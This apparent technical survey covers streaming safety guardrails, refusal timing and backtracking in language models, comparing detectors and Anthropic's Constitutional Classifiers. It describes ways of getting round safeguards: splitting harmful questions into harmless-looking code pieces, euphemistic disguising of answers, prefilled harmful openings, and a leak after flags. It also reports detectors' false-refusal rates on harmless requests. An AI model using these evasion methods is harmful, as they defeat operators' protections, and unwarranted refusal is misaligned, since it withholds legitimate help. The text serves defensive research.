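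| Model and test | No thinking | AsyncReasoning | Thinking first | Steps without writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 85% | 83% | 92% | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 85% | 91% | 91% | 632 |
| Qwen3-8B, ZebraLogic | 26% | 26% | 85% | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 84% | 94% | 94% | 1,919 |

Qwen3-8B paused when it needed to on the mathematics problems but almost never on the ZebraLogic puzzles, where it did no better than without thinking. (The ZebraLogic results should be treated with some caution because the paper gives two different sets of figures for Qwen3-32B.) Testing the pausing rule on one kind of task therefore doesn't show that it works on another, least of all on safety decisions.

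The opposite failure is stalling, in which the writer never gets permission to finish. It affected 6.4% of problems with the smallest model and 0.6% with Qwen3-32B. A safety rule that makes the writer wait will probably cause more stalls, so the system needs a time limit and a safe response to give when the limit expires.

### What the writer should wait for

For sensitive uses, Yakushev and colleagues recommend giving the thinker a head start on the safety check, and adding output filters and a way to stop the writer immediately. Their results and those for the speech models support some more specific rules:

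- **Accepting a request:** The writer should wait for an explicit decision that it is safe to help. The software should look for that decision itself, because a model can have enough thoughts to write the next paragraph of a harmful answer. Until then, the system should use only approved phrases.
- **Stating a conclusion:** The writer should wait until the reasoning has reached that conclusion. This matters most when the first word gives the answer away.
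- **New information from the user:** The system should hold back any speech it hasn't yet played until the thinker has considered the new words. If a sentence waits four seconds in the audio queue, the model has time for about 190 more tokens of reasoning before anyone hears it.
- **Uncertainty:** If the decision is missing, or "yes" is only slightly more likely than "no", the writer should stay paused. Designers should set the required margin using harmful and harmless requests, since accuracy on mathematics problems says little about it.

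More frequent checks also limit how much the writer can add before the system can pause it. With a check every 20 steps, that is up to 20 tokens, or about 15 words. On MATH-500, checking every 5 steps left accuracy unchanged but raised the total silence from 102 to 170 seconds. An operator could check often until the safety decision is made and less often afterwards.

For the caller with two medicines, the assistant needs about thirty words to fill the time that the 620 tokens of reasoning take. It could say, "I'm checking how those two medicines affect each other, which takes a few seconds. Please don't take them together until I've finished, and tell me if you're on anything else." If she says nothing more and the check is complete, the assistant can give its answer. The remaining 880 tokens take about 19 seconds, and the assistant can use that time to explain the answer and keep looking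 for mistakes.

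## Screening an answer while it is being written

A model can pass its own safety check and still write something harmful. A disguised request may get past that check, or the model may drift into dangerous detail halfway through an explanation. A streaming guardrail is a separate detector that checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway.

Streaming guardrails screen for content that the operator's policy forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon, but they don't check facts. If the assistant wrongly told the caller that her two medicines were safe together, a guardrail would probably let the sentence through, because it looks like ordinary health advice. A guardrail is more useful when a caller asks how to poison someone with the same medicines.

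### Why fragments are hard to judge

Most older moderation tools are detectors trained on complete answers that each have a single label. The simplest way to screen an answer as it is being written is to run such a detector repeatedly on the text so far. *From Judgment to Interference* measured how badly this works, using a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to classify complete answers.

Detectors in this field are usually scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful answers that the detector flags). Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers. The Qwen detector's macro F1 was 92.8% on complete answers and 78.6% on growing fragments of answers.

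False alarms caused the drop. On fragments, the detector caught 98% of harmful answers, more than it caught on complete text, but it passed only 63% of harmless ones, down from 93%. A long answer gives the detector hundreds of chances to make a mistake, and a fragment can seem more harmful than the full answer. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detector that blocks the phrase "how to overdose" in a text about preventing overdoses.

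If each fragment of an answer inherits the whole answer's label, the detector also learns from contradictory labels. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two answers that share a harmless opening, after which only one becomes harmful. The opening is labelled harmful in one example and harmless in the other, so ordinary training pushes the detector towards assigning a 50% risk to harmless text.

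Wang and colleagues define the streaming task as producing two outputs at each token:

$$(r_t, a_t) = f(x,\ y_{<t},\ y_t)$$

Here *x* is the user's request, *y*ₜ is the newest token and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the part of the answer before it. The verdict *r*ₜ is "safe" or "unsafe", and the action *a*ₜ is "continue" or "block". In the simplest version, one unsafe verdict blocks the rest of the answer, even if that verdict is wrong.

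### Teaching a detector when harm begins

One remedy is to train the detector on a label for every token. Labelling millions of tokens by hand would be very expensive, so *From Judgment to Interference* builds its training data, FineHarm, by having a language model label each sentence in about 29,000 answers. In harmful sentences, content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives count as harmful, while words like "of" count as harmless.

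The resulting detector, the Streaming Content Monitor, scores each new token and stops the answer after flagging *k* tokens as harmful. Raising *k* increased precision from about 84% to 98% but lowered recall from 99% to 91%. The detector was also trained to classify complete answers, with a penalty when that classification disagreed with its token scores.

The three sizes of the Streaming Content Monitor reached a macro F1 of 95.6% to 97.9% and stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. Harmless answers have to be monitored to the end. Harmful answers in FineHarm average more than 400 words, so 18% is about 75 words, or half a minute of speech. The training and test answers both came from FineHarm. On three other sets of answers, *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of only 74.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

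According to *Predict, Don't React*, Qwen3Guard-Stream, a widely used rival, is instead trained on labels that mark the earliest point at which an answer has become unsafe. Under its standard rule, the paper says, it flags an answer only after two unsafe verdicts in a row.

Labels for whole answers are much easier to obtain than labels for individual tokens, and several detectors use them to infer when an answer becomes unsafe. *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) first gives every token the label of the text it belongs to, then adjusts that label according to whether the token resembles typical safe or typical unsafe tokens.

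*Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that any risk in an answer builds gradually. Its detector is a small module attached to the model it protects. At each token, the module combines the model's internal state with a running memory of the risk so far. Training treats the first ten tokens of every answer as harmless and gives the last ten the answer's overall label. In between, it penalises the detector if its risk score falls or jumps around.

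The table shows why this timing penalty matters. It gives F1 scores on answers to prompts from WildGuard, a public safety dataset. In the last column, one flagged token is enough to flag the whole answer.

| Detector | Verdict at the last token only | Any flagged token counts |
|---|---|---|
| T5 (a small language model) | 71.1% | 41.0% |
| ShieldHead | 58.5% | 33.1% |
| Kelp without the timing penalty | 84.3% | 50.9% |
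| Kelp | 84.6% | 83.3% |

Without the penalty, Kelp performs almost as well as the full version except when it is used to stop a live answer. An operator choosing a guardrail should therefore ask for the score in the last column.

In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a detector's own risk scores to estimate where an answer becomes harmful. In the first round of training, every token of a harmful answer is labelled "harmful". In later rounds, the labels shift towards the places where the risk score rose. Compared with keeping the first-round labels throughout, this reduced false alarms from 137 to 38 but increased missed harmful answers from 10 to 31. F1 improved from 87.7% to 93.6%, but an operator worried about weapons instructions might prefer the version with fewer misses.

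*PGuard* (2026) is a detector for models that handle images as well as text. It trains on labelled segments, a compromise between labelling each token and labelling the whole answer.

Detectors that reuse the protected model's internal state are fast. Kelp adds 0.42 milliseconds per token and ADTGuard adds 2.33, while a model writing 50 tokens a second takes 20 milliseconds per token. But these detectors need access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial API don't have, and they may need retraining when the model changes. Li and colleagues found that a Kelp module for Qwen3-8B worked nearly as well when they trained it on answers from the related Qwen3-14B, but notably worse when they used answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

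### Reacting to single words

Fang and colleagues argue that detectors trained on token labels learn to react to isolated keywords. They had people mark the first unsafe token in each of 300 harmful answers, then compared that position with the point where each detector stepped in. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to step in before anything unsafe had appeared.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because every answer in the test did turn harmful. The early stops were therefore correct, and some may have come from recognising where the answer was heading. Harmless answers on sensitive subjects are a better test. Wang and colleagues used four sets of harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake, with GPT-4o writing the answers. When the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model screened the answers, 28.4% of the requests led to an unjustified refusal, compared with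 11.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. These figures may include some refusals by GPT-4o itself. The objection is therefore partly right, but a larger detector removes much of the problem.

Fang and colleagues' own detector, NExT-Guard, uses no token labels. It starts from a detector for complete answers and uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many separate features, ideally one per concept. Each feature *j* gets a score for how well it separates unsafe examples from safe ones:

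$$s_j=\frac{\mu_j^{\text{unsafe}}-\mu_j^{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{unsafe}}+\sigma_j^{\text{safe}}}$$

Here μ is the feature's average strength in each group and σ is its standard deviation. NExT-Guard keeps the best features, typically 32. At each token it adds up their strengths, weighted by *s*, and stops the answer if the total passes a threshold.

Fang and colleagues call the method training-free, although it needs labelled examples to pick the features, and they trained an autoencoder for their experiments. On answers, its average F1 was 84.3%, against 77.0% for the best other streaming method. That lead comes from one of the three benchmarks, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8% and the other method scored 63.7%. It was 3.4 points behind on one of the remaining benchmarks and 0.2 points ahead on the other.

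Another way to reduce unjustified refusals is to add a second check. In FreoStream, when the fast detector flags a token, a slower verifier predicts how the answer will probably continue, reasons about the result and classifies it as safe or unsafe. The system blocks the answer only if the detector and the verifier both classify it as unsafe. Adding the verifier cut unjustified refusals from 28.7% to 7.2% and raised the attack success rate only from 12.0% to 12.5%. However, the answer continues while the verifier runs, and the verifier can write up to 1,024 tokens. Unless the system holds the text back in the meantime, the user may read the harmful part before the system blocks the answer.

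### Forecasting the rest of the answer

*Predict, Don't React* trains a detector, StreamGuard, to predict how harmful the finished answer is likely to be. For a request *x* and the answer so far, *y*₍≤ₜ₎, the target is

$$V(x, y_{\le t})=\mathbb{E}\left[\,O(x,\ y_{\le t}+\text{continuation})\,\right]$$

where *O* is a safety judge's score for the completed answer, from 0 to 1, and the average runs over plausible continuations. The fragment "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, so a detector that looks for the point where harm begins may pass it. Its forecast is bad, because most continuations would be harmful.

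The researchers produced the training targets by cutting answers off at various points and having four models each write four continuations of every fragment. An existing detector scored all 16 continuations, and their average score became the fragment's target. Once trained, StreamGuard predicts this average directly, so it doesn't need to write continuations while a user waits.

On a test of 813 harmful answers, the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard intervened on time in 92.6% of cases and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, at the same size, intervened on time in 89.9% and missed 7.9%, or about 24 more answers. The two models had similar false alarm rates on harmless answers with alarming vocabulary, at 4.5% and 4.6% respectively.

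"On time" here means by the end of the first harmful sentence, so the user could have received that whole sentence. In 91% of the test answers, the first harmful sentence was the answer's opening sentence. The test therefore provides little evidence about answers that start well and turn harmful later, where a forecast should be most useful.

A forecast also depends on which models wrote the continuations. If the protected model is more cautious than those four models, the detector may stop answers that were about to turn into a refusal or a warning. An operator should check for this before using a forecasting detector with a new model.

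### Judging a sentence at a time

Words are easier to judge in a complete sentence. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole answer so far at the end of each sentence. The team trained its detector on 62,000 full and partial conversations, with extra examples cut off near the first unsafe sentence.

Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point. On one benchmark, training on partial answers as well as complete ones raised the share of harmful answers caught within two sentences from 61% to 89%.

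SentGuard did less well when Wei and colleagues retrained it and its competitors on the same data, scoring below Qwen3Guard-Stream on all five datasets. The gaps were 6 and 10 points on the two datasets where both detectors checked the text every ten tokens, a setup that is unfair to SentGuard because it cuts sentences in the middle. On the other three, where SentGuard received complete sentences, the gaps were between 0.5 and 2.7 points.

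Kelp also scored lower when a competing team tested it. Li and colleagues report an F1 of 83.3% when it guards Qwen3-8B on WildGuard prompts. Wei and colleagues measured 60.1% on the same benchmark, although they used the base version of Qwen3-8B, which has not been trained as an assistant. Published rankings of these detectors are therefore a poor basis for choosing one, and an operator will learn more by running two or three candidates on its own traffic.

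### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented deployment of a streaming guardrail is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. It might permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes training examples from the list, so Anthropic can respond to a new threat by changing the list and retraining the classifiers.

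*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first-generation system, which had one classifier for the request and another for the answer. At each token, the answer classifier estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Training at first counted each token's estimate separately, then gradually switched to the highest estimate so far, because that is what triggers a stop in real use.

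The best-known results of that work come from two systems. The first was a prototype that about 183 active testers attacked for an estimated 4,720 hours, looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in a field. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for use in a product.

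Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The human testers never attacked this version, so the thousands of hours of testing don't show how robust it is.

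Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful question across harmless-looking pieces, such as functions in a computer program, and tell the model to reassemble it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that a classifier that receives only the answer could not recognize the harm. Such tricks also make the model's answers less reliable for the attacker. On a set of hard science questions, two attacks of this general kind reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32% and 49%.

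Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that evaluates the answer together with the request. It took 50% more compute to run, so they put a check that needs less compute in front of it. In the final design, a linear probe (a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations) scores every exchange as the model writes. The most suspicious 5.5% of traffic goes to a larger classifier, and the final score is a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores.

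The probe's training addresses both problems with other token detectors. It averages scores over 16 tokens, so one odd word can't stop an answer. It also gives the most weight to the highest-scoring tokens, so it barely penalizes the probe for passing the harmless opening of a harmful answer.

The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of the eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

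| Design | Computing cost relative to the first row | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is the clearest gain. The evidence for better protection is weaker because serious jailbreaks are rare. Testers found one in about 198,000 attempts on the final design. At the first design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Skilled testers outside the bounty programme, using automated tools, also found universal jailbreaks for the third design.

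Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% and compare it with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The new architecture accounts for only a small part of this more than sevenfold drop, because they measured a rate of 0.073% for the older design. The 0.05% includes justified refusals, so false refusals were at most one in 2,000.

That is far below SentGuard's 7.41%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Few people ask Claude anything that resembles a question about nerve agents, while SentGuard covers eight kinds of harm and its test sets include many borderline cases. An operator who needs a general guardrail shouldn't expect a refusal rate as low as Anthropic's.

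These results also give little information about exposure. When Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, they counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point. They acknowledge that this method may underestimate the attack success rate.

### Holding text back or revoking it

The operator also has to choose whether to hold each piece of text until the detector has checked it or show it at once and withdraw it if the detector flags it.

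Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* tells developers to check each segment before displaying it. If a segment fails, the application should stop the model at once and either delete any harmful text already on the screen or replace it with a prepared reply.

A system may need to revoke text it has already shown, even if it checks each segment before showing it, because harm can build up across segments. For example, four steps of a recipe may each look harmless, and the detector may recognise the recipe only at the fourth step, when the user already has the first three.

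According to the guide, the application can either check each block of *N* characters once or check the latest *N* characters every time *X* new ones arrive. Overlapping checks cost more, but a phrase that would be split between two separate blocks will usually appear whole in one of the checks. Alibaba Cloud offers a faster service that keeps each check under 100 milliseconds, but recommends it only for separate blocks.

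*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes a way to enforce narrow, exactly written rules on streamed text, with the same result as running a specified check on buffered text. The guarantee doesn't cover paraphrases or harm that depends on context, so the method can only supplement a trained detector.

Holding text back adds little delay if the detector checks one piece while the model writes the next. Yu and colleagues simulated this with 160-token answers split into 16 pieces, each of which took 36 milliseconds to check. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds to the answer, while letting it keep writing added only 36 milliseconds, the time for the last check. This works as long as each piece takes longer to write than to check. Users also wait for the model to write the first piece, which takes 0.2 seconds for ten tokens at 50 tokens a second.

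Either rule fails if text keeps reaching the user after the stop signal. During Sharma and colleagues' tests, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the answers, but a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after each flag. At 50 tokens a second, that is about 2.6 seconds of text. Testers therefore need to record what the user receives as well as what the classifier flags.

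### How often to check

Each extra check is another chance to stop a harmless answer. If a single check raises a false alarm with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of wrongly stopping an answer after *n* checks is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The figures in the table are for a 500-token answer, a model that writes 50 tokens a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check and checks that take 0.1 seconds each. The last column also assumes that the detector recognises harmful text at the first check that includes it.

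| Rule | Checks | Harmless answers wrongly stopped | Added delay before the first words | Harmful tokens shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 1 | 0.1% | 10.1 s | 0 |
| Hold 25 tokens at a time | 20 | 2.0% | 0.6 s | 0 |
| Show at once, check every 25 tokens | 20 | 2.0% | none | up to 30 |
| Show at once, check every token | 500 | 39% | none | up to 6 |

The model takes half a second to write 25 tokens, which accounts for most of the 0.6-second delay. If the detector checked every token, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 25,000 per check to stop only 2% of harmless answers.

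Neighbouring checks judge almost the same text, so their errors are correlated. If a detector's mistakes depended entirely on the subject of the answer, 500 checks would be no worse than one, and it would wrongly stop 0.1% of harmless answers. The real figure probably lies between 0.1% and the 39% expected if errors were independent. The only way to find it is to count wrongly stopped answers, because it can't be calculated from the false-alarm rate per token alone.

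The same issue affects the rule of stopping after two unsafe verdicts in a row. If errors were independent, that rule would reduce wrongly stopped answers from 39% to about 0.05%. But if a false alarm on one token is followed by another on the next token half the time, stopping at the first alarm would end about 22% of harmless answers, and waiting for two in a row would still end about 12%. Averaging over 16 tokens, as Anthropic's probe does, should help more with short bursts of errors, but it would react more slowly to real harm.

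The zeros in the last column are also optimistic. If a detector needs 18% of a 500-token answer to detect the harm, it can't flag the answer until token 90. A system that holds 25 tokens at a time will have released 75 by then. For harm that emerges slowly, earlier detection helps more than a slightly larger buffer.

Whether to hold text back depends on what the detector is designed to find. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a harmful passage that the detector would catch. Holding 25 tokens delays each answer by 0.6 seconds, so users wait a combined 100 minutes for each harmful passage this keeps them from seeing. Most operators would accept that for weapons instructions, though perhaps not for mild swearing. False alarms also take up users' time. If a wrongly stopped answer wastes 30 seconds, a 2% false alarm rate adds an average of 0.6 seconds per answer, as much as the delay itself,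 and a 39% rate adds about 12 seconds.

A voice assistant has a stronger reason to hold its words until the detector has checked them, because it can't delete what it has already said. The wait can be only 0.2 seconds if the detector checks the first five tokens on their own, since writing them takes 0.1 seconds and checking them takes another 0.1. Speaking those five tokens takes about 1.7 seconds, which is enough time to write and check 50 more in two pieces, so the caller doesn't wait for the detector again. This works only if the assistant writes the text before producing the sound. Yu and colleagues point out that screening audio directly is harder, because harmful speech can unfold without clear sentence boundaries.

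## Refusing, correcting and withdrawing partway through

When a streaming guardrail stops an answer, the user may already have received part of it. The system can do nothing more, tell the user what was wrong, or replace the partial answer with something else. A model can also detect the problem itself and change its response partway through without a guardrail, although ordinary safety training gives it little practice at this.

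### Why a model that starts to comply tends to go on

Safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answers. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave models with and without safety training the same harmful answers and measured how much their predictions for each next token differed. The difference was large for the first few tokens and small afterwards.

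Opening with a refusal or an apology is enough to make a model look safe. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests. The version without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". In ordinary English, a refusal normally follows an apology like this, so safety training has to teach the model little more than to apologize first.

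The probability that a model gives a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is

$$P(h\mid x)=P(h_1\mid x)\times P(h_{>1}\mid x,\,h_1)$$

where *h*₁ is the first token of the answer and *h*₍>₁₎ is the rest. If training reduces the first factor to zero, the product is zero even when the second factor is still one. The model then passes an ordinary safety test, but if anything gets it past the first token, it will write the rest.

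Qi and colleagues supplied the start of a harmful answer and let Llama-2-7B-Chat continue. It produced harmful content 42.1% of the time after 5 tokens and 57.0% after 40. Later models had the same weakness. In Zhang, Estornell and colleagues' *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 harmful tokens.

This is another reason for a voice assistant not to say "sure" while the caller is still talking.

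Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training has this effect. The first is that people who write example answers rarely start with something harmful and then refuse. The second is that once a model has learned to open with a refusal, reinforcement learning almost never penalises it for what it would have written after a different opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical argument that training mainly changes the early tokens if a model tends to continue a text as it began, as pretrained models already do.

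Another problem with refusing only at the start is that the model has only the request to work from. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) points out that the request may not contain enough information to decide whether to refuse.

A response that begins with a refusal can still become harmful. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on harmful examples. For ten of the test requests, the model's initial probability of refusing was between 0.3 and 0.6. In nine of those ten, it began with a refusal and then produced harmful content. A guardrail should therefore keep checking the output after a refusal.

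### Training a model to refuse at any point

The obvious remedy is to train the model to stop partway through a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal. Half the time, they put between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, so the model learned to break off mid-sentence. When a response began with 5 harmful tokens, this training cut the rate of harmful continuations from 42.1% to 2.8%. With 40 harmful tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%.

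The protection weakens as the harmful answer gets longer. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained in this way. After 500 harmful tokens, it refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the test set, while the ordinary model refused at most 1.3% of the time. Just 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions cut the trained model's refusal rate at 100 tokens from 90% to 10%. An operator who customises a model should therefore repeat this test afterwards, even if the new training data is harmless.

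Newer training methods aim to make the effect last. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model in stages. Its measure of how strongly the model suppresses unsafe tokens was 9.0 on average between positions 20 and 100, up from 3.3 with standard training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it starts the reply, which delays the first word. When the researchers overwrote that decision, the reply became safer or less safe accordingly, so the decision does influence the reply. As of June 2026, *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still described truly deep alignment as "an open challenge".

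*Any-Depth Alignment* does not change the model's weights. Chat models receive a special marker that shows where their answer should begin, and safety training has taught them to refuse harmful requests at that point. If the system inserts the marker again in the middle of a harmful answer, the model often refuses there too. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the system makes a temporary copy of the conversation, adds the marker and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the system stops the real answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the answer.

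A faster version applies a simple linear classifier to the model's internal state at the marker to decide whether the answer is harmful, without generating any text. After 500 harmful tokens, this version stopped at least 99.7% of answers on every test set, while the version that writes a short continuation stopped 79% to 94%. A separate guardrail model, IBM's Granite Guardian, stopped 96% to nearly 100%, so the main advantage of the internal check over guardrail models is speed. The internal check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, while guardrail models took nearly 500 milliseconds on a 10,000-token answer.

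These tests don't measure exposure, which can reach 100 tokens if the checks are 100 tokens apart.

### Going back instead of stopping

A model can also learn to withdraw what it has written and try again. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce a special reset token when an answer turns unsafe. The software then returns only the text after that token. The earlier text stays in the model's context, which may help it write a safer second attempt.

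Backtracking reduced harmful answers to plainly harmful requests from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama-3-8B, and from 10.8% to 6.1% for the smaller Gemma-2-2B. The benefit was larger when the models chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, as many products do. Ordinary Llama then gave harmful answers to 14.4% of requests, and the backtracking version to 2.8%. When each request was tried ten times, the ordinary model gave at least one harmful answer to 66% of requests, and the backtracking model to 16%.

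The backtracking Llama reset in 49.9% of its answers to these requests, although the ordinary model gave harmful answers to only about 5% of them. The researchers acknowledge that some resets discarded safe text. Their training discouraged resets from a safe answer to an unsafe one, but not from one safe answer to another. Some of the other resets may have been needed because the ability to start again made the model's first attempts less careful. In one published example, the model wrote "Sure," in reply to a request for a violent manifesto, then reset and asked what the user wanted.

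A full reset throws away pages of useful code when the only problem is one offensive comment. *Backtracking for Safety* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead trains models to go back only to the bad passage. The model first repeats the passage to identify it, then writes a replacement. Each safety policy has its own token, so an operator can make the model backtrack more readily for one kind of content than for another.

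Repeating the passage takes time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), the model instead names the type of violation and gives the number of tokens to delete. The software removes that many tokens from the user's stream, and the model carries on. To create training examples, the researchers inserted harmful passages into good answers, so they knew exactly where each deletion should begin and how the answer should continue. A second round of training then rewarded the model for its own attempts:

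| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without backtracking | +1 |
| Deletes a harmful passage and continues well | +1 |
| Deletes a harmful passage but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes a harmless passage | −0.5 |
| Leaves a harmful passage in the answer | −1 |

The first two rows carry the same reward, so the model gains nothing by avoiding the harmful passage rather than deleting it afterward. Equal rewards are reasonable if nobody sees the deleted text. If the system shows or speaks its output immediately, the designer should make the second reward smaller.

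The published results show that the model relies heavily on deletion. One version gave harmful answers to 1% of harmful chat requests, compared with 24% for the ordinary model. When the researchers blocked the backtracking tokens, the rate rose to 18%. A product that can't delete text might therefore get only a small part of the advertised benefit.

The next table shows the main results alongside the evidence on harmless requests. The tests differ, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

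| Method and model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Evidence on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice at breaking off, Llama-2-7B-Chat, after 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% | Helpfulness score fell from 51.8% to 49.5% |
| Reset token, Llama-3-8B | 5.2% | 1.5% | Almost no resets on general tasks |
| Deleting a number of tokens, Llama 3 8B | 27% | 1% | General test scores changed by at most 0.3 points |
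| Internal check at the marker, Gemma-2-9B, after 500 harmful tokens | 98.7–100% | 0–0.3% | Check stopped 0.4% of harmless answers on sensitive topics |

Only the last row comes from a test designed to provoke false refusals, so the other rows give little information about them. Even the 0.4% is incomplete, because it counts only the stops that the check triggered. Gemma itself refused 14.0% of the same harmless requests, and a user would encounter both kinds of refusal.

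### Who sees the discarded text

A reset protects a reader only if the system held back the discarded text or can erase it before anyone reads it. If the text has already been sent, the safety score may apply to a different version of the answer from the one the user saw.

Suppose a chatbot holds its latest 50 tokens in a buffer before showing them, which adds a one-second delay at 50 tokens a second. If the model deletes a 30-token passage as soon as it has written it, the user sees none of it. If the passage is 80 tokens long, the first 30 are already on the screen. A full reset can come at any point, so only a system that holds the entire answer can guarantee that nobody sees discarded text. An operator who can't accept that delay could measure how late resets occur and choose a buffer that covers, say, 99% of them.

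Voice assistants have a larger natural buffer because they generate speech faster than they play it. At 50 tokens a second, an assistant has generated 100 tokens after two seconds of talking, and about 94 of them have not yet been played. However, other designs use the same spare capacity to reason during speech, and an assistant that uses most of its tokens for silent reasoning has much less speech in its buffer.

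The software also has to handle copies of the deleted text. A customer connected to the raw stream may receive the text along with the instruction to delete it. The text also stays in the model's context, so a user might recover it by asking what the assistant just removed. Once the answer is complete, the operator should remove the text from the conversation history that the model receives on the next turn.

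### Revising text on a screen

Live captioning systems change text that people have already seen, and their designers can measure how disruptive this is. *Re-translation Strategies for Long Form, Simultaneous, Spoken Language Translation* (Arivazhagan, Cherry and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that translates a sentence again from the start whenever it receives more of it, then replaces the old caption. The system can therefore correct a bad guess, which a wait-k system can't do because it can only add words.

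In their example, a German speaker says that new medicines may slow ovarian cancer, and the verb comes at the end of the sentence. After 3.5 seconds the caption reads "New Medicines may be ovarian cancer". At 4.2 seconds the speaker reaches the verb, and the caption changes to "New Medicines may slow ovarian cancer". The audience therefore sees a false and rather alarming statement for 0.7 seconds.

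Frequent changes of this kind make the caption flicker. The researchers measure flicker by erasure, the number of words that the system must delete from the end of the old caption before it can add the rest of the new one. If *o*ᵢ is the *i*th version of the caption and LCP is the longest opening that two versions share, then

$$E(i)=|o_{i-1}|-|\mathrm{LCP}(o_i,\,o_{i-1})|$$

Normalised erasure adds up these deletions and divides the total by the length of the final caption:

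$$NE=\frac{1}{|o_I|}\sum_{i}E(i)$$

Suppose a system shows "A B C", then "A B D E", then "A F D E G". The first two versions both start with "A B", so the system erases one word, C. The second and third have only the opening "A" in common, so it erases three words, B, D and E, even though it immediately puts D and E back. The final version has five words, so normalised erasure is (1 + 3)/5 = 0.8.

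Most changes happen near the end of the caption, where the translation depends on words the speaker hasn't said yet. One remedy is to hide the last *k* words until the sentence is complete. Another is to bias the system towards its previous wording. The table gives results for English talks translated into German. The delay is the average time until a word reaches its final form, and BLEU measures translation quality.

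| Method | Normalised erasure | Delay | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-translation alone | 2.11 | 4.13 s | 20.40 |
| Bias towards previous wording | 0.72 | 3.00 s | 20.03 |
| Hide the last 10 words | 0.53 | 5.98 s | 20.40 |
| Bias, and hide the last 5 words | 0.12 | 4.11 s | 20.17 |

The combination removes almost all the flicker at little cost in translation quality, but the bias would be dangerous in an assistant. The system mixes the model's probability for each word with a bonus for the word it chose last time:

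$$p'(y_j)=(1-\beta)\,p(y_j)+\beta\,\delta(y_j,\,y'_j)$$

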